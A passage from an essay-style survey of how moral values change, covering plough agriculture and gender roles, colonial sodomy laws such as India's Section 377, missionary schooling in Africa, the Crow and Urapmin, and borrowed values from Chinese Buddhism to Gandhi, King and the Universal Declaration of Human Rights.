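Hopster and colleagues chose the treatment of animals as their third case because the moral revolution, if it is one, has not finished. Vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines made it possible to raise animals in crowded sheds, out of public sight. Cameras and social media then allowed activists to show people what happened there. In a 2015 poll, nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America had been rising since the 1960s.

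Many people may disapprove of factory farming but think that giving up meat would be too great a sacrifice. Plant-based substitutes and meat grown from cells could reduce that sacrifice. Pleasants similarly argues that abolitionists were more persuasive because wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery. Other people may avoid the moral question altogether until they see an alternative.

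The causal claim is still a forecast. Vegetarian diets have long been available, and most meat-eaters have not adopted them. A substitute would therefore have to match meat in taste and price, and campaigners would still have to press the moral argument. Even a complete switch would not prove that values had changed, because people who bought cultured meat for its lower price might go back to beef if beef became cheaper. It would be better evidence of moral change if people refused meat from slaughtered animals even when it was cheaper.

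### The plough

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that ideas about women's role in society come from how people once farmed. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding small children, whereas someone using a hoe can stop at any moment. Where farmers used the plough, men worked in the fields and women worked more in and around the house, and people came to regard this as natural. This belief can persist after people stop farming, because they use it as a rule of thumb and build it into laws and customs.

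Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea with a database of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from plough users. They then compared countries, allowing for income and historical conditions such as climate and political organisation.

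| Outcome | Estimated difference between a population with only plough-using ancestors and one with none |
|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 12 percentage points lower |
| Firms with a female owner | 15 points lower |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 5 points lower |
| Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs | 19 points higher |

The first three rows compare countries, and the last compares districts in different countries on the same continent. The differences between extremes are large, but plough ancestry accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries in women's employment. Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt, and much of that variation has other causes.

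Between districts of the same country, the difference in attitudes to scarce jobs falls to 10 points and is only marginally significant, and the difference in women's employment disappears. Alesina and colleagues suspect this is because a person's district is a poor guide to her ancestry. When they used census records that list ethnicity, from eight countries, they found that women from plough-using groups were 4 points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district.

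Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough, which could also explain why ploughing is linked to unequal gender roles. "On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" addresses this problem by using the fact that ploughing helps more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Land suited to the first group predicts both plough use and less equal gender roles today. The paper also compares children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who grew up under the same laws and in the same job markets. Those whose families came from plough-using cultures held less equal views of gender roles, which suggests that parents pass on the belief itself.

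Later work has both supported and weakened these results. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that plough ancestry predicts women's employment but not men's, as expected if the effect is about gender. Vu also found more male dominance in the folklore of plough-using societies. But the immigrant results became much less precise once Vu allowed traditions to persist more strongly in some societies than in others. A machine-learning reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi (2024) found an even larger effect on women's employment, according to FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, a record of attempts to reproduce the study.

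A more general criticism applies to all research that links distant history to the present. Neighbouring countries tend to be alike, so two unrelated traits can easily seem connected. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns. A standard test gave a t-statistic above 2, the usual mark of a significant result, in 38% of the simulations, and above 4 in 8%. The main estimate of the plough's effect on women's employment has a t-statistic of about 4.2 and does not correct for this problem. When they reanalysed 30 studies of this type with stricter methods, the results of only two remained significant at the usual level. They stress that they are not refuting individual studies, and Vu's version of the plough result survived a different correction for geography. The plough probably had some lasting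 effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the original estimates suggest.

The plough also explains differences between societies better than changes within them. Hopster and colleagues point out that nobody knows what gender norms were like before farmers adopted the plough, so they call the case a divergence and leave open whether it was a revolution. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, although their ancestry presumably changed very little.

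### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes a far broader claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society obtains energy determines which forms of social organisation work best, and that these favour certain values. Foragers live in small, mobile bands where nobody can store much wealth, so they dislike hierarchy. They are fairly tolerant of violence because no ruler settles their disputes. Farming supports large populations that depend on organised and often forced labour, so farmers tend to accept the authority of kings, lords and husbands as right, and to accept violence mainly from those entitled to use it. Industrial economies work best with mobile, educated workers who can also afford to buy things. People in these economies reject political and sexual hierarchy, tolerate some inequality of wealth,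 and condemn violence more than foragers or farmers do.

Morris sums up his theory by saying that each age gets the thought it needs. He is describing which values survive competition between societies. A farming society could adopt equality, but he thinks it would tend to lose out to more hierarchical neighbours.

The book includes four replies. The classicist Richard Seaford objects to that summary, because the values that prevail in a society may be the ones its ruling class needs. He also points to the egalitarian ideas of ancient Athens, a city Morris treats as an exception among farming societies because of its trade. The historian Jonathan Spence finds that the book gives no sense of what life in these societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the systems that supply our energy collapsed.

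The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raises the most serious objection to Morris's theory. She distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and argues that values can support a society only if its members believe those values are more than a means of supporting it. A peasant who obeyed his lord only because hierarchy suits agriculture would not really believe in the lord's authority. Morris could reply that he is explaining beliefs without endorsing them, but then his theory gives us no way to judge whether farmers were wrong about hierarchy.

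Morris's pattern is plausible as a description of averages over thousands of years, but it is much less useful over decades. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ran on fossil fuels but were violent and hierarchical. Both eventually lost to more liberal rivals, but two defeats are weak evidence that competition reliably favours liberal societies. The theory also does little to explain why attitudes to homosexuality in Hong Kong and Canada have diverged while the two have grown equally rich.

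### The same device in different societies

Hopster and colleagues, like Danaher and Sætra, reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its values. There is good evidence against this view, which implies that the same device should have much the same moral effect everywhere.

The ventilator comes close to a fair test of whether technology alone changes moral views. In *Twice Dead* (2002), the anthropologist Margaret Lock compares North America with Japan, where hospitals had the same machines and surgeons had the same skills. A Harvard committee proposed treating brain death as death in 1968, and American law accepted the idea with little public argument. Japan's first heart transplant, also in 1968, led to a criminal investigation of the surgeon. The Japanese parliament did not recognise brain death until 1997, and then only for people who had agreed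 in writing to donate their organs and whose families did not object. Lock attributes the difference partly to distrust of doctors and to the view that dying is a process in which the family has a part.

In Germany, middle-class men took up duelling during the nineteenth century, often with pistols, and the custom lasted until the First World War. The historian Ute Frevert describes in *Men of Honour* how they adopted the aristocratic code. This casts some doubt on the explanation of the British case, since pistols and middle-class newcomers seem to have kept duelling alive in Germany.

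Morals can also change without the technology credited with changing them. Japan did not approve the low-dose pill for contraception until 1999, but surveys by the broadcaster NHK found that the share of Japanese who thought couples should wait until marriage to have sex had already fallen from 58% in 1973 to 26% in 1998. The pill itself was therefore not necessary for this change, though access to birth control may have contributed, since condoms and legal abortion were available throughout.

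Scholars sometimes disagree about a device's effect even within one society. Danaher and Sætra describe a dispute over washing machines and other household appliances. On one account, the appliances freed American women to take jobs, and people then began to expect them to do so. On the other, families demanded cleaner clothes, and women did as much housework as before.

Values left by an older technology sometimes shape how people use a newer one. Ultrasound can tell parents the sex of a foetus. In *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn report that societies with a history of plough farming have more boys relative to girls, and attribute this to a preference for sons that parents act on through selective abortion. Parents elsewhere use the same scan mainly to check the baby's health.

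## Moral colonisation: values imposed by a stronger society

In moral colonisation, one society controls another's courts, schools and land and brings in its own values through that control, whereas ideas and devices can also spread between countries without force. Moral colonisation has no standard theory, but we can break a typical case into five steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
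|---|---|
| A stronger society takes control of a weaker one | Its officials want land, labour or taxes and leave morals alone |
| Officials and missionaries bring in new laws and schools | The police ignore the laws, or parents keep their children at home |
| People who conform gain jobs, schooling and status | The reward is too small, or neighbours despise those who take it |
| Later generations accept the new values as their own | Families obey in public and teach the old values at home |
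| Courts, churches and schools outlast the coloniser | A new government repeals the laws, or local people change what the schools and churches teach |

A grandmother may follow a new rule because she fears a fine, her daughter because it helps her at work, and her granddaughter because she believes in it. The granddaughter's belief is sincere, and she may not know that the rule was once foreign.

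While the coloniser is still in charge, observers can't easily tell whether people believe in the imposed values or only pretend to (preference falsification). Independence is a partial test, because people who were only obeying should drop the imposed rules soon afterwards. But a law can also survive because too few people care enough to repeal it.

### Section 377 and its descendants

The British introduced the Indian Penal Code in 1860. Section 377 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* (Han and O'Mahoney, 2014) cites research on the motives behind the code: officials feared that soldiers and administrators without wives would turn to sodomy in India, and wanted to Christianise local custom. Colonial magistrates elsewhere were often amateurs with few law books, so they copied ready-made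 codes, above all India's and one that Queensland adopted in 1899.

We can still see in a former colony's laws which code it copied. Outright International traces Ghana's criminal code of 1892 to a draft that a British jurist wrote for Jamaica, which treated consensual acts differently from non-consensual ones. O'Mahoney (2021) reports in *The Criminalization of Homosexuality in Colonial History* that Ghana still had a sentence of three years, while other former British colonies in Africa had seven, ten or fourteen years, or life. The choice of draft explains this difference better than the idea that Ghanaians happened to disapprove so much less than other Africans.

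By the time activists challenged Section 377 in court, Indian officials were defending it as India's own law. In 2003 the Ministry of Home Affairs argued that it "only reflects the perception of the society" and had suited Indian values when it was introduced. Human Rights Watch, in *This Alien Legacy* (2008), called this argument "sheer amnesia", because British governors had imposed the section undemocratically.

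Human Rights Watch is right about the law's origin, but that doesn't show what Indians believed in 2003. The ministry also claimed that Indians tolerated homosexuality less than the British or Americans did. This may well have been true by then, and the law itself may have helped to make it so. Han and O'Mahoney discuss the legal scholar Ryan Goodman, who studied South Africa and argued that religious leaders can cite a sodomy law as proof that the community condemns the acts. There is also a risk of romanticising the period before the British, since people can disapprove of something without making it a crime.

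The Delhi High Court ruled against the ban in 2009. The Supreme Court restored it in 2013, then struck it down for consenting adults in 2018.

### How much Britain explains

Han and O'Mahoney compared the laws in force in 185 countries in mid-2010. Almost 70% of states with legal systems of British origin criminalised homosexual acts, against about 24% of other states. Allowing for religion, wealth, inequality, democracy and human rights treaties widened the gap. For an otherwise average country, the estimated probability of a ban was 4% without a British legal origin and almost 80% with one. France had dropped its own ban in 1791, so it mostly did not impose one on its colonies.

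Han and O'Mahoney also asked whether British rule made the bans harder to remove. Among states that had repealed a ban after independence, former British colonies had taken 75 years on average, French ones 29 and Spanish ones 94. Counting from 1945 instead, the average was 48 years for British colonies and 47 for Spanish ones. They conclude that the evidence does not support the claim that Britain "poisoned" the prospects for repeal, although former colonies of any kind were slower than states that had never been colonies. In a shorter summary, they say that this should give campaigners hope.

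The finding about repeal is much weaker than the one about origins. The average times to repeal leave out every country that still had its ban, and most former British colonies did. Suppose that ten colonies inherit a ban, two repeal it after 40 years, and eight still have it after 60. The average for the countries that repealed is 40 years, but most of the colonies have already had the ban for longer. Han and O'Mahoney partly address this by noting that the British colonies with bans had been independent for less time than the others. The Spanish average also combines two separate waves of repeal. Ten of the 18 former Spanish colonies had repealed their bans by 1900, and most of the others did so in 1971 or later.

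Their data also cover only the laws on the books, not enforcement, which they call a big limitation. A country that no longer enforces its ban is counted the same as one where police raid bars.

When England and Wales legalised sex between men in 1967, many colonies were already independent, so the change came too late to undo the laws against it that Britain had imposed there. According to the University of Hong Kong, a British prime minister later said she deeply regretted the colonial laws but did not apologise.

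In 2018, 72 states had bans on homosexual acts, and 38 of them had once been under some form of British rule, according to Singapore Unbound's *Out of Step*, a review of Han and O'Mahoney's later book. The total had fallen to 65 UN members by mid-2026, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month*, and Outright International finds colonial origins or influences in the laws of 48. But in 2025 the number of states with bans rose for the first time in almost a decade. Trinidad and Tobago, a former British colony, reversed the court ruling that had decriminalised homosexual acts, and Burkina Faso adopted its first ban. Senegal tightened its existing law, and a wave of arrests and violence followed. Saint Lucia, however, decriminalised homosexual acts, and Botswana formally deleted its colonial provisions more than six years after its courts had struck them down.

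Burkina Faso and Senegal were French colonies. So were Algeria, Cameroon and Mauritania, which brought in bans in 1966, 1972 and 1984, after independence. British rule explains why so many countries started out with a ban, but not why politicians elsewhere have chosen one since.

### What the missions changed

Colonisers also tried to change values through schools. About 5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were Christian in 1900, and about 57% are today. Missions provided most of the formal schooling in the colonial period. But Meier zu Selhausen (2019) shows in *Missions, Education and Conversion in Colonial Africa* that Africans did most of the teaching, and that schooling spread only where Africans wanted it.

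Parents could also refuse mission schooling because they objected to the missions' rules. Missions insisted on monogamy and meant to spread it through their schools. *The colonial struggle over polygamy* argues that this lowered the demand for schooling in areas where men traditionally had several wives.

Researchers have looked for lasting effects by comparing places that had missions with places that did not. *Missionary Legacies of Gender Equality* combines the locations of European-run missions with surveys of about a million people in 28 African countries. Near former missions, girls' schooling is closer to boys' today and women have more say in their households, but the gap between men and women in paid work is no smaller. Women's say in their households is the closest of these measures to a value. Many other studies measure schooling or local wealth, which may have changed without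 people changing their minds about what is right.

The larger difficulty is that missionaries chose where to settle. They tended to start in healthier, richer and more accessible places, which might have developed differently anyway. Suppose a country has 100 market towns and 100 remote villages, and that 60% of girls in the towns and 40% in the villages would finish school with or without a mission. If 80 of the towns and 20 of the villages get a mission, the average completion rate is 56% in places with missions and 44% in places without, a gap of 12 points even though the missions had no effect.

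Poor records can make this worse. Many studies take the locations of missions from old atlases, which leave out more than 90% of the stations in most African countries. The atlases are more likely to include early and important stations, which were usually in better-off places. In Ghana, the estimated effect of missions on development is twice as large with atlas data as with fuller records, and it shrinks further when researchers allow for more of the reasons missionaries chose a place.

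People also chose whether to live at a mission. If ambitious families moved there, their descendants might have done well anyway. *When selection trumps persistence* uses an 1849 mission census from South Africa's Cape Colony to separate the effect of mission schooling from the effect of who moved in and out, and concludes that selection matters more.

The economic effects of missions remain in dispute. In *Christianization without Economic Development*, Jedwab and Meier zu Selhausen tried six ways of isolating the effect of missions in Ghana between 1828 and 1932. They found no link with local economic development, though some results pointed to better education. In *Development Interventions in Africa's Historical Borderlands*, Cermeño, Quintigliano and Weisdorf (2026) start from the premise that missions did bring a long-run advantage, and use night-time lights around 3,365 early mission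 stations to study whether it persists near the borders of old ethnic homelands. Missions helped to make much of Africa Christian, but how far they changed other values is much harder to establish.

### The Kikuyu and female circumcision

In the late 1920s, Protestant missionaries in central Kenya campaigned to stop Kikuyu Christians from having their daughters' genitals cut, a practice then called circumcision. The dispute came to a head in 1929. *The Clitoridectomy Controversy in Kenya* (Luongo, 2000) describes how it drew in bodies made up mostly of men: the colonial government, local councils, the British Parliament and the Kikuyu Central Association, a political organisation that opposed the missions.

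Missions began requiring members to renounce the practice. Thousands of Kikuyu Christians left instead, and in the early 1930s they founded independent churches and schools.

The campaign had changed what circumcision meant. A mother who had her daughter circumcised had been following custom and preparing the girl for marriage. Now she was also taking her people's side against foreigners, at a time when white settlers held land that the Kikuyu regarded as theirs. Suppose a mother puts the harm of cutting at 5 and the benefit for her daughter's marriage at 4. Without the campaign, she would give it up. But if giving it up now looks like siding with the missionaries, and she puts the loss of her neighbours' respect at 3, she will continue, though her opinion of cutting itself need not have changed.

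Nobody seems to have counted how many girls were cut before and after 1929, so the evidence that the practice grew stronger is that Kikuyu left the missions in large numbers and circumcision took on a political meaning. The Kikuyu were also divided. Some Christians thought faith should replace the custom, and a rival party, the Kikuyu Progressive Party, called for its abolition.

Chinese opponents of footbinding could present their cause as patriotic, even though foreigners had started it. In Kenya, the missionaries' demand made a Kikuyu reformer look like their agent. Those who walked out rejected the demand but remained Christians and still wanted schools.

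### A virtue with nowhere to go

A value can also disappear without anybody teaching a replacement. The Crow, a people of the American West, had built their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting other tribes for hunting grounds. Near the end of the nineteenth century they moved under pressure to a reservation where they could do neither. Decades later, their chief Plenty Coups said of that time, "After this nothing happened."

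In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear considers what those words might mean if they were literally true. Taylor (2007) explains the argument in his review, *A Different Kind of Courage*. A Crow warrior showed courage by planting a stick in front of an enemy and defending it to the death. This counted as a coup, and the men with the most coups had the highest honour. The stick marked a boundary that the enemy had to recognise, which mattered to a people who followed the herds and had no fixed borders.

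On the reservation, a Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but without wars between tribes, nothing he did with it could count as a coup. Lear likens the Crow to someone in a world without restaurants, where there is no such thing as ordering, rather than to a diner who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead.

The Crow still admired courage but no longer knew what would count as a brave act. This change is missing from Danaher's list of additions, removals and re-rankings, since nobody had shown the Crow that courage was bad and they had not ranked it below something else. It was also more damaging than losing a profession would be today. A violinist whose concert halls all close can still be a good parent or friend, but war was part of almost everything the Crow did. Children took their names from a famous man's exploits, women gained honour from their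 husbands' deeds, and people prayed above all for success in war.

Plenty Coups responded by drawing on a dream in which his people would survive if they learned, like the chickadee, by watching others. The dream did not show what a good life would look like afterwards. Lear calls this radical hope, meaning hope for a good that people don't yet have the concepts to describe. Plenty Coups led the Crow into farming, urged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington that kept large territories in Crow hands. Lear sees this as a new and more general kind of courage, the ability to stay steady when facing a future nobody understands.

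The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the American government, and its record of broken agreements supports his view. Lear declines to choose between Sitting Bull and Plenty Coups. Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly, since he cooperated warily and for his own people's sake.

This account relies heavily on a biographer's record of what Plenty Coups said in old age. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant and was working out what he might have meant. The book therefore makes a good case that a value can lose its application, but it can't establish how most Crow experienced the change.

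The interview also describes a later use of the phrase "counting coups" that Plenty Coups could not have imagined. When Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups.

### The Urapmin and their two rankings

Eriksen and Hämäläinen group the Crow with the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, but the Urapmin are harder for any theory of moral colonisation to explain, because they largely adopted Christianity on their own initiative. According to the publisher's summary of *Becoming Sinners* (Robbins 2004), they began sending young men to study with Baptist missionaries who lived among their neighbours in the 1960s. The whole community converted in the late 1970s, after Papua New Guinea had become independent.

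Robbins explains that the older Urapmin ethic of relationships already required balance. A good person needed some wilfulness, to start new relationships by pushing others to garden or hunt with her, and some respect for law, to honour the relationships she already had. Even lawful acts caused resentment, since a gift to a sister could have gone to an in-law. But people could accept that a life rich in relationships would involve some anger.

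In their Christianity, God will judge each person alone, and anger is a sin whatever good comes of it. This reverses many verdicts.

| Conduct | Older ranking: relationships first | Christian ranking: a soul fit for salvation first |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing others to join a new garden | Good, if balanced by respect for existing ties | Sinful, because it imposes one's will |
| Giving to one relative and so angering another | Acceptable, if one's relationships do well overall | Dangerous, because anger harms the soul |
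| Withdrawing from marriage negotiations to stay calm | Selfish, close to being a "rubbish" person | Good |

With both rankings in force, almost any social act was wrong by one standard or the other. Many Urapmin worried constantly, especially because they thought Jesus might return at any moment. They feared coveting a neighbour's crops on the way to their own gardens. They confessed their sins to a pastor or deacon, then danced until they believed the Holy Spirit had thrown the sins out of their bodies. Robbins saw three ways to end the conflict, though none was in sight when he wrote. The Urapmin could abandon Christianity, find a reading of it that valued relationships, or reorganise their society around individuals.

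Other scholars doubt that Christianity is so individualist, arguing that it fosters relationships among converts at least as much as individualism. Robbins (2015) replies to them in *Dumont's hierarchical dynamism*. If the sceptics are right about the Urapmin, the two rankings were less opposed than the table suggests, but the Urapmin's evident distress would still need explaining.

Unequal power still played a part. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that people have to feel humiliated by their own way of life before they will give it up, and Robbins has used this idea to explain change in Melanesia. On that view, a people can freely choose a foreign religion partly because the foreigners seem so much stronger. The Urapmin fit the definition of moral colonisation only loosely, since nobody imposed the new values on them and the old values were only partly displaced.

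### The charge of "ideological colonisation"

Pope Francis brought the idea into present-day politics. In Manila in January 2015, he warned against an "ideological colonisation" that sets out to destroy the family. On the flight home, he gave an example from 1995. An education minister needed a large loan to build schools for the poor, and the lenders agreed on condition that the schools use a textbook that taught gender theory.

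If the story is accurate, it is a fair example of the process, with a powerful lender, a school and a reward for conforming. Missions did something similar when they tied schooling to monogamy, which makes the criticism awkward coming from a pope. But Francis was not defending laws against homosexuality, which he called unjust in 2023.

Western governments have used their power to promote gay rights abroad. In December 2011 the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, told a United Nations audience in Geneva that gay rights and human rights were "one and the same", and the United States announced that it would use aid to promote them. Han and O'Mahoney also describe research by the sociologist David Frank and colleagues, who argue that sodomy laws have been abolished too quickly in too many countries for domestic causes to explain it. Critics are therefore right that outside influence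 matters, but that influence is not necessarily imposition, since ideas also spread by example.

Defenders of human rights campaigns reply that local people ask for help. The Naz Foundation, an Indian charity that works on HIV, brought the case against Section 377, and a Motswana brought the one that ended Botswana's ban. It would be odd to call it colonisation when Indians ask an Indian court to remove a British law. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink describe a common pattern in which activists whose own government ignores them find allies abroad, who put pressure on that government.

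Such activists are sometimes few and often dependent on foreign grants, as critics can point out. But most reform movements begin with a few people, and a minister who speaks for "our culture" doesn't speak for everybody in it either. Opponents of gay rights get foreign help too, so foreign money is a poor guide to which side is local. ILGA World reports that Ghana's parliament passed a bill against LGBTQ people a few days before a large foreign-funded conference opposing gay rights opened there.

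A more useful test is who can refuse. A poor government may not be able to turn down a loan, whereas activists who invite a foreign lawyer can usually send her home. Conditions on aid are therefore closer to colonisation than legal help or publicity are, and local dissidents have sometimes made this distinction themselves. When Britain threatened in 2011 to cut aid to countries that persecuted gay people, dozens of African activist groups signed a statement against the cuts. They warned that gay people would lose services along with everyone else and be blamed for the loss, and that gay rights would look even more like a Western import.

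## Moral cross-fertilisation: values borrowed and remade

The African activists who objected to Britain's threat to cut aid were defending gay rights, an idea that had come to them partly from abroad. In moral cross-fertilisation, people encounter a foreign value, take the parts they want, translate them into local terms and rank them among their own values. The remade value sometimes spreads back to the society it came from.

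The arrival of Buddhism in China illustrates these steps. Merchants and monks brought it along the trade routes from about the first century. Chinese converts welcomed its teaching on rebirth, but the monk's life offended them, because a son who left home and stayed celibate deserted his parents and gave them no grandsons. Preachers answered with the story of Mulian, a monk who rescues his dead mother from hell, and argued that saving a parent's soul was the greatest service a son could perform. Family duty remained as important as before, but becoming a monk was now seen as one of the best ways to fulfil it. Little of this reached India, though Chinese Buddhism spread to Korea and Japan.

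The historian Gregory Schopen, however, found inscriptions in India that record monks making gifts for the benefit of their parents, so the Chinese may have been emphasising something already in the religion rather than adding to it.

Three questions help to separate this kind of borrowing from imposition:

- Could the borrowers have refused without serious loss?
- Did they alter what they took?
- Did the lender change too?

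A case counts as cross-fertilisation only if the answer to each of the first two questions is yes. If the answer to the third is also yes, it is the fuller, two-way form. Chinese Buddhism meets the first two conditions but mostly fails the third.

### Learning from a rival tradition

It is harder to explain why anyone would judge a foreign value to be better than their own. People can judge only by their own standards, which would seem to favour the values they started with. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre worked on this problem for decades. Lutz dates MacIntyre's mature work in ethics from a 1977 essay on "epistemological crises", and MacIntyre developed his theory most fully in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988).

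For MacIntyre, a tradition is an argument that people carry on over generations about what is good and how to reason about it. The people within a tradition can usually repair it themselves. A review in The New York Review of Books uses an example from Aristotle about an old homicide law in the Greek city of Cyme. The citizens could have dropped the law without help from foreigners, because it relied on bad evidence and clashed with their other principles of justice.

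In an epistemological crisis, a tradition's members keep finding new contradictions, and their usual methods only produce more. MacIntyre says that a way out has to solve the problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and keep some continuity with the old beliefs. If the members can't find one, but some of them learn a rival tradition from the inside, as an immigrant learns a language, they may find that it explains their tradition's failure better than their own tradition can. They then have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is better on this point. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes such a conversion as a movement towards greater intelligibility, and therefore not irrational.

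MacIntyre's model is Thomas Aquinas, who taught theology in Paris in the thirteenth century. Theologians there followed Augustine, who held that the human will is corrupt and that nobody can reach the good without God's grace. Aristotle's lost works had recently returned to Western Europe, partly through Arabic translations and commentaries, and they seemed to explain nature and ethics without revelation. Some theologians wanted to keep Aristotle out, while some philosophers taught him with little regard for doctrine. Aquinas knew both traditions thoroughly. On MacIntyre's reading, he used Augustine's idea of the will to explain why people who know what is good still choose against it, which Aristotle had explained poorly. He took from Aristotle an account of the virtues and of practical reasoning that the Augustinians lacked.

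Aquinas's treatment of pride shows how he remade a borrowed value. Aristotle admired the "great-souled" man, who thinks himself worthy of great honours and is right. Christians admired humility. Aquinas kept both as virtues by giving them different objects: a person should think highly of himself in view of the gifts God has given him, and little of himself in view of his own failings. Aristotle would hardly have recognised this reason for thinking highly of oneself. Many of Aquinas's colleagues did not welcome his remaking of Aristotle. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, several of them close to Aquinas's views, and the Church made him a saint only in 1323.

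Critics object that MacIntyre has no neutral standard for comparing traditions, so he cannot say that one is better than another. He replies that nobody has such a standard, including the liberal philosophers who think they do, because theirs also grew out of a tradition. He argues that people can still rationally judge a rival tradition to be better than their own when their own fails by its own standards and they can see the rival succeed at problems they consider serious.

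This reply works only if a tradition's members admit that they are in a crisis. It cannot settle a dispute between two traditions whose members are content with them, and people who treat every difficulty as a test of faith may never admit to a crisis. It also doesn't account for the cause of the crisis. Once the Crow were on the reservation, they had good reason to learn from the Americans, but American pressure had put them there.

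### Non-violence from Thoreau to King

Non-violent resistance is probably the best-known modern case of a borrowed value. In the usual story, Thoreau influenced Tolstoy, Tolstoy influenced Gandhi, and Gandhi influenced Martin Luther King. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

In July 1846 Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in Concord, Massachusetts, because he refused to pay tax to a government that permitted slavery and was at war with Mexico. In the essay now called *Civil Disobedience* (1849), he argued that a just person should openly stop cooperating with an unjust state and accept prison for it. He was not committed to non-violence, and in 1859 he defended John Brown, who had led an armed raid in the hope of starting a slave revolt.

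The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy supplied the ban on violence. In *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* (1894), he took Jesus's command not to resist evil literally and concluded that Christians must refuse to serve in armies or courts. Thoreau was probably a minor influence on him. In 1901 Tolstoy listed Thoreau among the American writers who had specially influenced him, but the book's first chapter discusses two other Americans, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and the minister Adin Ballou, and Tolstoy's main source was the Sermon on the Mount.

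The link from Tolstoy to Mohandas Gandhi is much better documented. Gandhi read the book in South Africa in 1894 and later wrote that it overwhelmed him. In 1909 he asked Tolstoy for permission to publish *A Letter to a Hindu*, in which Tolstoy argued that a trading company had subdued two hundred million Indians only because they took part in their own subjection. The two men corresponded until shortly before Tolstoy died in 1910, and Gandhi named a settlement near Johannesburg Tolstoy Farm. In a 1935 letter, Gandhi denied that he had taken civil disobedience from Thoreau, saying that the resistance in South Africa was well advanced before he read Thoreau's essay.

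Gandhi turned a private refusal into an organised mass campaign. In September 1906, Indians at a meeting in Johannesburg swore to go to jail rather than submit to a new registration law. Gandhi disliked the English term "passive resistance" because it suggested weakness, so his newspaper held a competition for a better one, which led to *satyagraha*, or holding firmly to truth. He connected the method with *ahimsa*, the Hindu and Jain ideal of harming no living thing, and with Indian customs of protest. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he recalled how a prince apologised after villagers offended by his order began to abandon their village. Tolstoy had wanted Christians to withdraw from the state, but Gandhi used non-violence to negotiate with a state and eventually to replace it.

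King read Thoreau as a student, and after hearing a talk on Gandhi around 1950 he bought half a dozen books about him. Yet when the bus boycott began in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, its leaders spoke mainly of Christian love. By King's own account, people began to mention Gandhi only about a week later, after a white woman compared the two movements in a letter to the local newspaper. In early 1956 there were still guns in King's house. Bayard Rustin, an organiser who had visited India, and the pacifist minister Glenn Smiley helped persuade him to adopt non-violence as a principle as well as a tactic. King later wrote that "Christ furnished the spirit and motivation while Gandhi furnished the method." He combined that method with the organisation and preaching of the black churches, and with an appeal to rights that the American constitution already promised. In his *Letter from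 Birmingham Jail* (1963), he cited Augustine and Aquinas on unjust law to defend breaking segregation laws.

A chain of four famous men leaves out most of the people who spread the idea, such as the black theologian Howard Thurman, who met Gandhi in India in 1936. It also makes influence seem to run in only one direction. Thoreau read the *Bhagavad Gita* at Walden Pond, and Tolstoy headed chapters of his letter with sayings of Krishna, though neither fact shows that they took non-violence from India.

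### Drafting the Universal Declaration

Non-violence spread through books, letters and visits, so historians have to reconstruct who took what from whom. The sources of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) are easier to trace because delegates debated the text in person and the United Nations kept minutes. Much of the delegates' starting material was European. *Article by Article* calls the first sentence of Article 1 a virtual rewrite of the opening of the French declaration of 1789.

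P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, was a philosopher and playwright. *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* (Roth, 2023) quotes Chang's 1933 remark that when dogmas are challenged and old formulas stop working, cultures "may mutually fertilize each other". Chang wanted China to change on its own terms and rejected parrot-like imitation of the West.

The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947) reports that on 17 June 1947 Chang said the draft of Article 1 should add something to "reason" as a mark of human beings. He had in mind the Confucian virtue of *ren*, which he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness", and he offered "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" as English equivalents. The drafters accepted the idea, but the final text, which says that people "are endowed with reason and conscience", keeps only part of it. In English, a person can have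 a conscience alone, whereas *ren* is a relation between people. Both Roth and the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Chinese have no concept of human rights* conclude that "conscience" does not match what Chang meant.

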